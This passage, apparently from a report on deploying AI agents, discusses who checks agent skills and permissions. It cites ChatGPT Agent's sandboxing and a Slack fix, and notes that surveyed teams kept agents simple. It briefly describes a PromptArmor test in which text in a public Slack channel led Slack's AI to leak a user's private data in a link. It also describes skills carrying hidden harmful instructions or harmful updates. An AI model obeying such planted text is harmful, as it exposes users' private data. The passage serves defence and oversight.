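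The best reply is that phones and web browsers have long had solutions to this problem. Stores check add-ons from outside developers, users grant them limited permissions, and the stores can withdraw harmful ones. A skill could similarly have its own lifecycle, in which the store tests it and it passes through a gate when the user installs it. That would help, but it would also change the division between stages by giving the store a duty that nobody had before.

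A store's checks would have limits as well. A skill may contain instructions in ordinary language that look harmless until the agent applies them to a particular user's files. Its author can also publish a harmless version, wait for people to install it and then release a harmful update, so the store should check each update too. Narrow permissions protect users even if the store misses something. An add-on that converts currencies for the invoice agent needs current exchange rates but not access to the wholesaler's mailbox.

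### Where the division has worked

Failures attract more attention than uneventful use, so the cases above probably make the division look worse than it is. ChatGPT Agent is a more favourable example. OpenAI controls both the model and the software around it and can see how people use the product. It tested the agent itself and published the results. It runs the agent on a separate virtual computer with limited network access and requires approval for sensitive steps. The design, the tests and the runtime controls therefore all concern the same system. Staufer and colleagues still list ChatGPT among eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. Most agent developers couldn't organise the work this way, because they depend on another company's model.

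The division can also work across companies. In 2024, researchers at the security company PromptArmor showed in a controlled test that text in a public channel on Slack, the workplace chat service, could lead Slack's AI to put a user's private information in a link. Kota recounts that Slack investigated, released a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Testing before release had missed the fault, but outsiders found it at runtime and the developer repaired it, helped by the fact that they reported the fault instead of exploiting it.

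Other successes come from giving agents less to do. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes agents at Duke Energy that coordinate engineering simulations for planning the electricity grid. Engineers review the results and make the decisions. At DBS Bank, chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents help prepare credit memos, and people remain responsible for the final analysis. Lorica warns that most published results of this kind come from vendors or the companies using the agents.

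A larger study supports the same conclusion. According to *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025), Melissa Pan and other researchers surveyed more than 300 teams with agents in production. Reliability was the teams' main difficulty, and they mostly coped by keeping their agents simple. In 68% of cases, the agent took fewer than ten steps before it needed a person. The survey left out teams whose agents never reached production, so it can't show how often this approach succeeds. It also dates from 2025, and agents can now work on much longer tasks.

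The wholesaler could follow the same pattern by having its agent prepare the payments and an employee send them, though this would save less time than it had hoped.
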